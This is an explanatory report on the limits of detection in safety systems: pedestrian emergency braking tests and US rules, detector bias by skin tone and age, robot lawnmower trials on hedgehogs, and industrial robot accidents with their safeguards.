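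A familiar object can also be dangerous in the wrong place. A rubbish bin is normal on the pavement but an obstacle in the lane, where a detector that looks for strange textures may miss it. Mu and colleagues made over 6,000 training images by moving background objects from Cityscapes scenes onto the road. Adding these images raised LARAD's average precision on RoadAnomaly from 92.1 to 94.1. The gain is modest, and RoadAnomaly consists largely of unfamiliar objects, so the result doesn't directly show that the network has learned to detect misplaced familiar ones.

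*The Elephant in the Room* (2018) shows that a misplaced object can disrupt an ordinary detector. The researchers cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it around. The detector sometimes missed the elephant, and in one position labelled it a chair. Other objects in the room also changed labels or disappeared from the results, even when the elephant didn't cover them.

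The detector is old, the published examples don't give an error rate, and the edges of the pasted images may have caused some of the errors. But if the same failure occurred on a road, a car could fail to detect a farmer because he was standing beside a cow. Developers could test for this by pasting animals beside pedestrians in ordinary street photographs and counting how many pedestrians their detector then misses.

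## Emergency braking for children, at night and in unusual clothing

Few drivers own a car with driverless software, but almost every new car in the United States has automatic emergency braking (AEB). The system monitors the road while a person drives and brakes when a collision looks imminent. The pedestrian version has to recognise people with hardware cheap enough for a family car, usually a camera and sometimes radar as well.

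Automatic emergency braking cuts the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% on average, according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. But Kidd and Spivey (2025) note in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* that this benefit disappears on unlit roads at night. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in the dark.

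### When the car has to brake

The software detects a person, tracks them over several frames and estimates how soon the car would reach them:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

If that time gets short and the person's path crosses the car's, the system warns the driver and then brakes. For a car at speed v with a steady braking deceleration a, the last moment at which it can still stop short is

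time to collision = v ÷ (2 × a)

The Uber test car braked at an average of about 9 m/s² in police tests. At that rate, a car going 25 mph needs 7 metres to stop, so it has to start braking at least 0.6 seconds before it would otherwise hit the person. At 45 mph it needs 22 metres and has to start 1.1 seconds before. The person is then more than three times as far away, so they appear less than a third as tall in the image, and the headlights illuminate them less.

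The higher speed also makes the person's intentions harder to judge. Suppose someone is walking into the road at 1.4 metres per second and would be struck a quarter of the way across the front of a car 1.8 metres wide. At the last moment when a car travelling at 25 mph can still brake in time, the person is about 0.4 metres outside its path. At 45 mph, they are about 1.1 metres outside it. Many people stand that far from passing traffic without intending to step out, so a system that brakes early enough at 45 mph will sometimes brake for someone waiting at the kerb.

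### Tests with moving dummies

Testers pull a dummy across a track on a motorised platform while a car drives towards it. They vary the car's speed, the light, the size of the dummy and the point on the front of the car that would hit the dummy. In the US, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 makes such tests a legal requirement for new cars and other light vehicles. Automatic emergency braking must work at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian, as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

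In the pedestrian tests, an adult dummy crosses from either side, stands in the lane or walks along it. When it crosses, the car approaches at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). Testers run some of these scenarios in daylight and repeat them in darkness with low beams and with high beams. In another test, a child dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles as the car approaches at up to 50 km/h (31 mph). Testers run the child test only in daylight. Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) includes later amendments, one correcting an error in the scenario with the hidden pedestrian.

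The car passes only if it doesn't touch the dummy. Slowing from 37 to 5 mph before contact would probably save a life, but it would fail the test. A carmaker also has to certify that its cars comply across the whole range of speeds, so their braking must be very consistent. If a car avoids contact in 95% of runs and an inspector does 20 independent runs, the car has only about a 36% chance of passing them all (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

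Consumer tests show how far ordinary cars are from that standard. AAA, the American motoring club, tested four cars in 2019 and found that pedestrian braking was ineffective at night. In daylight at 20 mph, the cars hit a child dummy in 89% of runs when it darted out from between two parked cars. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that the share of night-time runs in which cars avoided hitting a dummy rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025.

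### A deadline that may move to 2031

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, issued the rule in May 2024. Large carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small-volume manufacturers have another year. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed adding two years to both deadlines.

NHTSA has proposed extending the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from 2029 to 2031, and the proposal is open for comment for 60 days. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts a change, as Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm's analysis from earlier in 2026, explains. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the extension sound final, as does Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*, which reports that major carmakers "now have until" 2031. The Alliance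 for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, has also asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule, but that challenge is on hold.

NHTSA says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In its preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. This is compatible with AAA's results, because a car that avoids the dummy 60% of the time has improved a lot but would still fail the rule. The agency also worries that carmakers might be unable to certify some models, which would make them illegal to sell.

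It has also asked for data on false braking. Truck drivers have described sudden braking for guardrails and the shadows of overpasses, according to Land Line, and NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks since 2023. The rule doesn't cover heavy trucks, but a carmaker that lowers its braking threshold to pass a night test could cause the same problem in cars.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group finds the delay especially odd because the government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. The weaknesses that NHTSA describes are at high speed and in low light, so there is a case for allowing more time for those tests. But NHTSA could keep the 2029 deadline for the slower daylight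 tests, including the one with the child.

### Reflective clothing that two cars ignored

People who walk beside roads at night often wear reflective clothing so that drivers notice them. Kidd and Spivey, who work for IIHS, tested whether it also helps pedestrian braking. They drove three small SUVs from the 2023 model year at 25 mph towards an adult mannequin crossing the road in the dark. The mannequin wore one of four outfits: black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips around the limbs and joints. The road was unlit or had street lighting of 10 or 20 lux. (US guidance recommends 20 lux at crosswalks.)

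The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, but the Subaru Forester hit it only once. The table shows how much each car slowed before impact with its low beams on.

| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% on the unlit road, but slowed under street lights | 30% unlit, 31% at 10 lux, 84% at 20 lux | 100% |
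| White | More than 40% under street lights | About 34% in any light | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 53% unlit, 58% at 10 lux, 62% at 20 lux | 100% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one run |

The Honda's results are the most troubling. Under street lights it slowed for a mannequin in black, so it could detect a person in that light, but it didn't slow at all for a mannequin wearing the running jacket under the same lights. The jacket helped the Mazda on the unlit road but seemed to make it slow less at 20 lux.

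The test was small. Kidd and Spivey planned up to three runs for each of 26 combinations of outfit, lighting, headlight setting and crossing direction, and stopped early when the result was clear. The Subaru's 53 runs averaged about two per combination. The percentages could easily change in a repeat, and three models can't represent the market. But chance is unlikely to explain why a car never slowed for the strips in either crossing direction or under any lighting.

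People can recognise a walking body from the movement of its joints alone, which is why reflective strips on the wrists, knees and ankles work well for human drivers. But detectors learn mostly from images of complete bodies, and under headlights the strips become bright bars separated by dark clothing. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars' software may have registered these bars as fragments instead of a human form. A camera that shortens its exposure to compensate for the bright strips could also capture even less of the body. Neither explanation is proven, because the carmakers haven't published their detectors' output.

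The Subaru may have done better because its system compares the views from two cameras to estimate how far away something is. This could reveal a solid body even when the outline looks odd. A plain box of the same size would be a useful test. If the car also brakes for the box, it has a safeguard that works without classifying the object.

AAA's later tests used the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear, and the effect again varied between cars, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. So the IIHS result probably isn't a quirk of the mannequin's outfits. Real safety vests usually have reflective strips on fluorescent material, which Kidd and Spivey didn't test and which might preserve more of the outline than strips on black. Reflective clothing is still worth wearing because it helps the human driver, who is still in charge of the car, and it is up to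 carmakers to fix their detectors.

### Does skin tone affect detection?

The photo classifiers described earlier mislabeled Black people and young people as animals more often than other people. For emergency braking, a more basic question is whether a detector misses some groups of people more often than others.

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) compared how well detectors found lighter- and darker-skinned pedestrians in BDD100K, a large collection of images from American roads. They and paid online workers sorted the pedestrians by skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how easily skin burns. The detectors' average precision, a measure that accounts for both missed people and false alarms, was 4 to 10 percentage points higher for lighter-skinned people. Time of day and objects blocking the view didn't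 explain the gap. The training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people, which may have contributed.

However, the main test had only 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues estimate the margin of error for one model and n people as

± √(ln(1 ÷ 0.05) ÷ n)

For 100 people, this gives about ±17 percentage points, far more than the gap. They calculate that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. The formula is conservative, and the gap appeared with several models and settings. But repeated tests on the same 487 people can't rule out that the darker-skinned group happened to be in harder pictures.

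Wilson and colleagues' sample also leaves out most of the difficult cases. It includes only people whose bounding box covered at least 10,000 pixels, because workers couldn't reliably judge skin tone in smaller ones. Those people were fairly close to the camera, and a car usually needs to detect people well before they are that close.

### Children, women at night, and a finding that disappeared

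Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, using eight published detectors and 8,311 images from four sets of street photographs. Two people labeled each pedestrian as male or female and as an adult or a child. For skin tone, the team reused Wilson and colleagues' BDD100K labels, so the two studies' skin-tone results are not independent. They counted a person as missed if no box from the detector overlapped the correct box by more than half, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

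The final version, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), has different results as well as a different title.

| Difference in miss rate | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Children compared with adults | 19.7 points higher | 20.1 points higher |
| Darker skin compared with lighter | 7.5 points higher | About 0.4 points lower |
| Women compared with men | 1.1 points higher overall, 3.5 at night | Significant only at night |

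Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for almost all of the skin-tone gap in the first version. The average difference across the other six was only 0.2 points. YOLOX and RetinaNet had each missed exactly 38.78% of the darker-skinned people, a strange coincidence for two separate networks. In the final version, both missed only about 2 to 5% of darker-skinned people at every level of image contrast. The earlier result therefore looks more like a processing error than a real property of the detectors. The researchers have replaced the 7.5-point figure, so citations of it are out of date.

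The two studies leave the effect of skin tone unsettled. Wilson and colleagues used a stricter score and trained their own models, so the gap they found could be real even though Li and colleagues found almost none. Any effect is also likely to be smaller than in face photographs, because clothes cover most of a pedestrian's body.

The result for children is much firmer. In the final version, the eight detectors missed about 44% of children and 24% of adults on average, and every one did worse on children. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate, missed 26% of children and only 5% of adults. Everyone in the pictures was at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, so these were not especially hard cases.

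The difference between women and men at night also remained in the study's revised version. The four detectors built specifically for pedestrians had nearly the same overall results in both versions. In the first version's night images, they missed women about 4 percentage points more often than men. The cause could be height, clothing or where people were standing, and the study doesn't separate these.

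### Is it only a matter of size?

Li and colleagues think detectors miss children mainly because children are small. They found that the boxes around children, and around missed people in general, tended to be smaller than average. But they didn't compare children and adults who appear the same size in the image, which would show whether anything besides size matters. They tested whether detectors missed children more often than adults because the data had fewer children (591, against 19,524 adults) by randomly removing up to 80% of the adults. The gap barely changed, as one would expect, because random removal leaves the remaining adults just as easy to detect.

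Size might explain the gap without making it any less dangerous. The height of a person in an image is roughly

height in pixels = F × body height ÷ distance

where F depends on the lens and the sensor. Suppose F is 1,000 and a detector needs 50 pixels to recognise someone. It can then detect an adult 1.75 metres tall from 35 metres away, but a child 1.15 metres tall only from 23 metres. A car driving at 40 mph needs 18 metres to stop if it brakes at 9 m/s². It would have almost a full second to confirm that the adult is there before it has to brake, but only 0.3 seconds for the child.

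The gap between children and adults could be wider at equal distances than it is in this sample, which excludes everyone shorter than 50 pixels. That rule removes children at distances where it still keeps adults, so the remaining children were probably closer to the camera on average.

In the study's first version, all eight detectors missed a larger share of children at night than by day. The exact rates are unreliable, because the night images contained only about 70 children and the researchers later revised several detectors' results. Still, the difference between night and day is a reason to run the US rule's child test in the dark as well.

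### From research detectors to cars on sale

The eight detectors are research programs published between 2015 and 2021, and their miss rates shouldn't be read as the failure rates of cars on sale. A carmaker trains its own detector on its own images, often adds radar, and can use many frames before deciding. Misses in consecutive frames aren't independent, however, because a child's small size and dark coat still make detection hard in the next frame. If they were independent, a detector that missed a child in 44% of frames would miss the child in ten consecutive frames only about once in 3,700 attempts.

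Among the newer tests of production cars, the IIHS clothing study used the same adult mannequin throughout, so it can't be used to compare children with adults or women with men. AAA's comparison of 2019 and 2025 shows that night-time braking has improved, which tests of research detectors can't show. To find out whether a production car misses children more often than adults, a tester would have to send child and adult dummies along the same path at the same speed, by day and at night, and record the distance at which the car first responds. That distance is more informative than whether the car hit the dummy, because it could reveal a late response at 20 mph that would be fatal at 40 mph.

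Skin tone is harder to test on a track. Testers could change the colour of a dummy's face and hands, but they would need to check that the material reflects visible and infrared light as skin does.

### Patterns designed to hide the wearer

Some researchers have designed clothing to make detectors miss the person wearing it. *Adversarial T-shirt!* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a shirt printed with a computed pattern that hid its wearer from YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time, in 57% of video frames. A detector can therefore miss a person in plain view, but the result carries over poorly to moving cars. Such patterns usually work best against the detector they were designed for. They also have to keep working through changes in distance, angle, light and creasing for long enough to defeat the car's tracking, and a printed pattern doesn't hide a body from radar or lidar. But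 these extra sensors protect the person only if the car brakes in response to what they detect. Two of the three cars in the IIHS study had radar, so at least one of the two that did not respond to the reflective strips had it as well. For road safety, ordinary clothing that accidentally defeats a detector is the more pressing problem, because millions of people wear it.

### The people a standard dummy doesn't represent

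Testing organisations use dummies built to detailed specifications so that a camera or radar responds to them much as it would to a person. Standard dummies make tests repeatable and allow fair comparisons between cars, but Kidd and Spivey warn that using them may also encourage carmakers to design software around the dummy. Passing the test shows that a car brakes for an upright figure of standard build in standard clothes, which is only weak evidence that it will brake for people who look very different.

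Someone in a wheelchair is lower than a standing adult, and the chair hides part of the body. Many test dummies have moving legs because radar can pick up the swing, but a wheelchair user's legs don't swing. A crouching adult might be 0.9 metres high and, with the camera in the earlier example, would reach 50 pixels only at 18 metres, which is the stopping distance from 40 mph. A person carrying a large box or a ladder has a broken outline, like the mannequin with reflective strips. The woman whom the Uber car killed in Tempe was pushing a bicycle, and the car's software had no suitable category for that.

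A costume can hide the face, limbs and body shape all at once. Halloween is probably the hardest evening of the year for a pedestrian detector, because small children in strange outfits are out beside dark roads. The generated minivans showed that a classifier can cope with each unusual feature and still fail on the combination, so separate tests with a child, darkness and odd clothing wouldn't establish how a car would respond to all three together.

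Testers cannot try every combination, but they could make it harder for carmakers to design for the test. Suppose a consumer group keeps a pool of 50 outfits, postures and loads, and secretly picks five at random each year. A car that fails on ten of the 50 would have about a 69% chance of facing at least one of those ten. Its maker would have a good reason to fix the general weakness instead of tuning the system to one dummy. Most of these tests would be cheap, because a tester can dress an existing dummy in a costume or strap a box to it. A wheelchair test would need a new dummy and a way to pull it across the track, but neither is a serious obstacle.

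At 20 mph, a car could protect all of these people by braking for any solid object in its path, because it needs to detect objects only a few metres ahead. At 45 mph, it has to decide whether to brake while the person may still be outside its lane. It can't brake for every solid object beside the road, so it needs some way to recognise a person who may be about to step out, including one in a costume or a wheelchair.

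## Robot lawnmowers tested on hedgehogs

A robot lawnmower moves at roughly 1 mph, so it could stop for any solid object just ahead without recognising it, unlike a car at 45 mph. But its blades spin a few centimetres above the ground, usually with nobody watching, on lawns where children crawl and hedgehogs feed. Biologists began testing the machines because hedgehogs are declining in several European countries. Their results are also relevant to children, since a hand resting on the grass is as low and soft as a small animal.

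### Collisions with dead hedgehogs

Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, drove 18 models of robot lawnmower at hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They tested each model on four animals, from a juvenile under 200 g to a large adult of 900 g or more. They placed each animal in three positions, making 216 runs in total: on its side with its back to the mower, on its side with its belly to the mower, and upright facing it. The mower usually started 3 metres away, so it arrived at full speed with its blades turning.

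No mower detected a hedgehog before touching it, not even those with ultrasonic sensors or a camera. Some mowers nudged the body and turned away. Others drove over it, causing injuries that ranged from small punctures to severed legs, disembowelment and, in one case, partial decapitation. Of two Honda models with blades that fold back when they hit something hard, one caused no blade injuries in 12 runs and the other caused them in 8 of 9.

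None of the mowers detected the juveniles under 200 g, but in 36 of the 54 runs with them, the body was small enough to pass beneath the blades with no visible injury. The wheels might still have bruised a live animal. The counts for individual models exclude these runs.

Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, tested 19 mower models on hedgehog carcasses, most weighing 250 to 600 g. The probability of injury rose with body height up to about 7 cm and fell for taller animals. A likely reason is that a very low body fits under the blades and a tall one hits the front of the mower, while a body of medium height passes under the front edge and reaches the blades. The peak is approximate because the carcasses had only eight different heights.

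In the 2023 tests, only one run ended without contact. When the researchers repeated it, the mower drove over the hedgehog, so they suspect that in the first run it had reacted to something larger in the background, such as their camera. The newer models generally did less harm than the older ones. None of the 19 models had a camera, though one had radar. Husqvarna and STIHL supplied mowers for the study, and the team tested 17 of the models at Husqvarna's headquarters, so the work was not fully independent of the industry.

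The evidence is less clear on which design features protect hedgehogs. In the 2021 tests, fixed blades caused injuries in 54% of the counted runs, and pivoting blades, which fold back, in 14%. Mowers with a skid plate, which shields the blades, caused an injury in one of 38 runs. But repeated runs with one mower aren't independent, and the safer features tended to occur together. The 2023 analysis allowed for differences between mower models and found no clear effect of any feature. It included only two mowers with fixed blades, so it could easily have missed an effect.

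### Which protections need a label?

Most of a mower's protections work without identifying anything.

| Protection | What triggers it | Needs a label? |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and skid plate | Nothing, since they are always in place | No |
| Pivoting blades | Hitting something harder than grass | No |
| Bump sensor | Pressure on the shell, or extra strain on the wheel motors | No |
| Lift and tilt sensors | Something raising or tipping the mower | No |
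| Ultrasound or radar | An echo from something ahead | No |
| Camera that avoids obstacles | Any detected object | No |
| Camera that gives people and animals more room | The label "person" or "animal" | Yes |

The European standard for these machines, EN 50636-2-107, sets limits for several of them. According to SIST (2021), the Slovenian edition of an amendment to the standard, a mower that bumps into something must stop moving forward within

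t = D ÷ v

where D is the distance from the mower's front edge to the nearest point the blades can reach, and v is its speed. At 0.4 metres per second, with the blades 20 cm behind the front edge, the mower has half a second. This rule should stop the blades from reaching whatever the front edge hit, provided that the bump sensor responds.

A hedgehog may be too light to trigger a mower's bump sensor. Under the standard, a mower may press against an obstruction with up to 260 newtons for the first half-second and 130 newtons after that. A loose body on grass can resist with a force of at most roughly its own weight, about 4 newtons for a 400 g hedgehog. A mower could therefore meet the limit and still push the hedgehog along, or ride over it, without its bump sensor registering a collision.

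If the mower rides up over the body, the lift or tilt sensor is the next protection. Once either responds, the blades must stop within 2 seconds. A mower that kept rolling at 0.4 metres per second for that long would travel 80 cm, far enough to carry slowing blades over the animal. This protection also depends on the sensor responding at all. BSI, the British standards body, published the standard with a note that its committee had voted against it and considered the lift sensor's 60° operating angle excessive.

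The standard also allows sensors that work without contact. If a mower relies on one to slow down before an impact, the sensor must respond to an upright cylinder 7 cm wide and 40 cm high that is the same colour as the background and the same temperature as the air. This is a good test of whether the sensor can detect an object without recognising it, because the cylinder has no face, body heat or familiar outline. But a sensor aimed 20 cm above the grass could pass the test and never detect a hedgehog or a hand.

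With newer cameras, the mower's response also depends on how the camera labels an object. Husqvarna claims that its camera identifies an object, and that the mower then slows and gives extra space to people and animals but can pass close to furniture and toys. Mistaking a crawling child for a dog would do little harm, because both get the extra space, but if the camera mistook the child for a toy, the mower could pass close to the child. If the camera missed the child altogether, only the protections that work by contact would remain.

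### A foot probe and a hedgehog dummy

The official safety tests use probes shaped like feet. CENELEC, the European committee that writes the standard, added a probe for a child's foot in *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A1:2018* (2018). In the tests for an adult and a standing child, the mower is stationary on a hard, flat surface while a tester pushes the probe towards the blades from every side, tilting it by up to 15°. The tester stops when the sideways force reaches 20 newtons, when the housing lifts or moves, or when the probe touches the path of the blades. The mower fails if the probe enters that path.

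A later amendment, CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A2:2020* (2020), added a test for the foot of a kneeling child. The mower runs in automatic mode during this test, which is much closer to a real accident.

To design a comparable test for hedgehogs, the researchers first had to find out how live ones react to a mower. In *Facing Danger*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) sent a mower without blades towards 50 hedgehogs and stopped it before it reached them. The most common reaction, in 43% of cases, was to stand still with the snout tucked in. Many hedgehogs evidently don't run away, although they can outrun Husqvarna's mowers.

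The proposed test uses two dummies, one 7 cm high and the other at least 10 cm. A running mower approaches each dummy 60 times: 20 times head-on and 20 times from each of two angles. The result depends on the worst of the 120 runs:

- If the mower only nudges or flips the dummy, or avoids it altogether, it earns the label "safe for hedgehogs".
- If it drives over the dummy even once, it can't have the label.
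- If the blades injure the dummy even once, it fails.

A mower can pass the foot tests and still fail the hedgehog test because the tests measure different things. In the standing-foot test, the foot pushes against a stationary mower, the housing blocks it, and the test ends as soon as the housing lifts. In a collision with a hedgehog, the danger starts when the housing lifts, because the mower is still moving and its blades are still turning. The kneeling-child test uses a running mower, but its foot-shaped probe may meet the housing quite differently from a small, loose body.

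Neither collision study ran the official foot tests on its mowers. The models were sold in Europe, so they presumably met the version of the standard in force when their makers designed them, yet some injured most of the hedgehogs they hit.

The proposed test also has gaps. By the rule of three, 120 runs without an injury show only that the injury rate is probably below 2.5%, and a mower with a true rate of 1% would achieve that result about 30% of the time. The test has no dummy for juveniles under 200 g, which no mower detected. The dummy also has to behave like a real body. Frozen and thawed carcasses gave similar results, which suggests that firmness matters little, but the team tested only 12 frozen ones. In 2023 the team was still developing the dummy and wanted others to validate the procedure before CENELEC adopted it.

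### What this means for a small child's hand

Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer organisation, has used artificial limbs to test robot mowers. The Star (2018) reports that in one of these tests, all eight mowers recognised a standing child as an obstacle, but two drove over the dummy feet of a crawling child. According to *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation «Stiftung Warentest»* (Jungfer, 2022), safety for children and small animals was still a weakness four years later.

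*Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"* (Jungfer, 2024) reports that seven of the eight mowers in the 2024 round met the European standard for children's feet. Stiftung Warentest also applied tougher tests for children's arms and feet, marked every model down on safety, and rated none "good" overall. These results are more direct evidence about children than any hedgehog test, and they show that meeting the standard doesn't rule out an injury.

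A hand is difficult to protect because the blades can reach it before the mower touches the rest of the child. Suppose a toddler sits on the lawn with one arm stretched 25 cm towards an approaching mower, palm on the grass. If the mower's front edge passes over the hand and the blades begin 20 cm behind that edge, they reach the fingertips while the shell is still 5 cm from the child's body. The bump sensor has had nothing solid to hit, and the child's weight doesn't help because it isn't resting against the mower.

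A flat hand, perhaps 2 cm thick, might pass under blades set at 3.5 cm, as the smallest hedgehogs did. But fingers curl, and a startled child will lift the hand or grab at the machine. The most dependable protection is a housing too low for a hand to fit under, though it must also let the grass through.

The standard gives hands some attention, since SIST (2015) lists a finger probe among its test equipment. Probes of that kind usually check whether a finger can reach a dangerous part through an opening, not what a moving mower does to a hand in its way. A better test would attach a soft arm to a toddler-sized dummy, lay the hand flat in some runs and curl it in others, and repeat each position as often as the hedgehog researchers propose.

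### Do cameras solve the problem?

A camera could prevent contact altogether, which none of the mowers in the two collision studies did reliably. Husqvarna claims that an infrared camera lets its system work at night with "consideration of wildlife" (*Husqvarna introduces four new robotic mowers to its Automower NERA range*, Landscape & Amenity, October 2025). The company's announcement gives no detection rate for hedgehogs or children.

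There is little independent evidence for such claims. The 2021 study included only 11 counted runs with a camera-equipped mower. Three ended in a blade injury, but that camera is now at least six years old. *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a motion by the Green group in the German parliament, mentions a 2025 test in Germany in which five models did not reliably avoid hedgehogs. It also mentions newer tests that found substantial progress, especially in mowers that combine cameras with laser sensors.

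That progress is plausible, because a laser can measure a low shape that a camera fails to separate from the grass. But the motion gives no avoidance rates and isn't a careful source on experiments. It places the 2021 study in Denmark and mentions dummies, although the team tested 17 of the 18 mowers in Sweden and used only carcasses.

A mower with a camera may not use it to detect animals. Some use it mainly to find the edge of the lawn, and two camera models in Stiftung Warentest's 2024 test had trouble even with that. *Robot mower tested* (2025), from the magazine selbst ist der Mann, covered eight mowers that navigate by satellite, camera or laser, and failed one of them over safety.

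There is good independent evidence that mowers sold up to 2023 had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and that some models did far less damage than others. The claim that a camera protects hedgehogs in the dark still relies mainly on the makers' own statements. A simple test would be to run the proposed procedure at night, with the dummy half hidden in longer grass, and record how far away the mower is when it first reacts. Repeating these runs with a toddler dummy would test the claim about people.

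### Keeping mowers indoors at night

Hedgehogs are mostly active after dark, so a ban on night mowing protects them even if a mower's sensors are poor. Cologne, Leipzig, Mainz, Göttingen and Munich had imposed limits by May 2026, according to Ebner and colleagues. In November 2025, eight German states asked the federal government for national restrictions.

According to the motion, the Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research recorded 370 hedgehogs with cuts between June 2022 and September 2023, and 47% of them died. Other garden tools, such as trimmers, may have caused some of the cuts, but injured hedgehogs tend to hide, so the true number of victims could be higher.

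Cities can hardly check whether mowers are running in private gardens at night, so the motion proposes building the limit into the mowers' software. From 2027, new models would be unable to mow from an hour before sunset until an hour after sunrise, whatever the owner's settings, with exceptions for sports clubs. Makers would have to send free updates to suitable mowers already in use, and by 2030 every new model would need to pass a standard hedgehog test. An opposition party made these proposals in May 2026, and they had not become law.

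Restricting mowing to daytime would not protect a hedgehog that is out in daylight, so Rasmussen and colleagues also advise owners to check the lawn before starting the mower. The restriction could slightly increase the risk to children, because all mowing would move into the hours when they play outside. A family with a toddler would still have to keep the child off the lawn while the mower is running.

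## Factory robots that stop without recognising a person

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man in his forties at a packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The plant used the robot to lift boxes of peppers onto pallets. The man worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensor when its arm pressed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest. News outlets around the world reported that the robot had mistaken him for a box.

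### What the police said

That version came from the local police, who believed the day after the death that the sensor had recognised the man as a box, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. An agency report in The Korea Times, *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), repeated the claim, and The Telegraph's *Man crushed to death by robot that mistook him for a box* (2023) put it in the headline.

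A day later, the police gave a different account, reported in The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023). The head of investigations said the robot was not an advanced AI machine but one that "simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets". Another officer, speaking anonymously, said, "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box." He said security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the arm.

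The second account is more convincing because it draws on video and explains what set the arm moving. But police were still investigating whether the machine was defective, though early evidence pointed towards human error. Neither account names the type of sensor or shows that the robot had a classifier.

The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to. A simple sensor on a palletiser (a robot that stacks goods on pallets) detects only that something is at the pick-up point, and the controller treats it as a box. Such a robot "identifies" a box without being able to distinguish it from anything else.

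A robot can kill a person without any recognition being involved, as happened at an Australian fertiliser factory. According to WorkSafe WA's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), a machine operator entered the fenced area around a robot palletiser while the robot still had power. He accidentally activated a light sensor, and the robot's arm trapped him against steel rollers. The fence had a gap that people could squeeze through without triggering any safety device.

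Both sensors appear to have detected something correctly, but this was dangerous because a detection made the arm move on these machines. A safeguard that works for any body has to stop the machine when it detects something.

The Asia Business Daily reports 355 casualties from industrial robots in South Korea between 2011 and 2020, including 29 deaths. In 53% of the cases, the robot caught or pinched someone. The newspaper also describes a robot arm that killed a woman while she was cleaning, after a colleague accidentally started the machine. Better person recognition might have prevented some of these deaths, but switching off the power would also have prevented some.

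### Fences, light curtains and laser scanners

Factories have traditionally kept people away from moving robots with a fence, and opening its gate stops the robot. Where goods have to pass through, a light curtain, which is a row of infrared beams between two posts, can replace part of the fence. The robot stops when anything interrupts a beam. A laser scanner sweeps a beam in a flat plane, often at about shin height, and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. The robot stops if anything is inside a boundary the installer has set.

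None of these devices has to tell a person from a dog or a trolley. But a palletiser is harder to guard because boxes have to pass in and out while people have to stay out. Installers often solve this with "muting", in which extra sensors briefly switch off the light curtain when something breaks their beams in the order and timing expected of a pallet. This is a crude form of classification, and it can make the same kind of mistake as a camera, since a person walking close beside a pallet might get through. Narrow openings and short time limits reduce the risk.

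A light curtain at the entrance also can't detect someone already inside. The restart button therefore belongs outside the fence, where the person pressing it can see the whole area. Workers who go in to clean or repair a robot should first isolate it from its power supply. In July 2026, a Queensland court sentenced a food packaging manufacturer after a robot arm reactivated, knocked a worker over and broke three of the worker's ribs. The summary from the state's Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor lists not isolating the robot among the failings.

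Some jobs, such as checking a sensor, may require the robot to be powered on. For these, ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, provides a slow mode with a top speed of 250 mm per second. The worker holds a three-position switch, and the robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. The robot stops if the worker lets go or clenches the switch in panic. Police did not say in their accounts whether the man in Goseong had such a switch.

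### What a safety rating requires

A sensor that protects people has to meet stricter requirements than one that finds boxes. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, grades safety functions from performance level (PL) a to PL e. PL d, a common requirement for stopping an industrial robot, means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous use.

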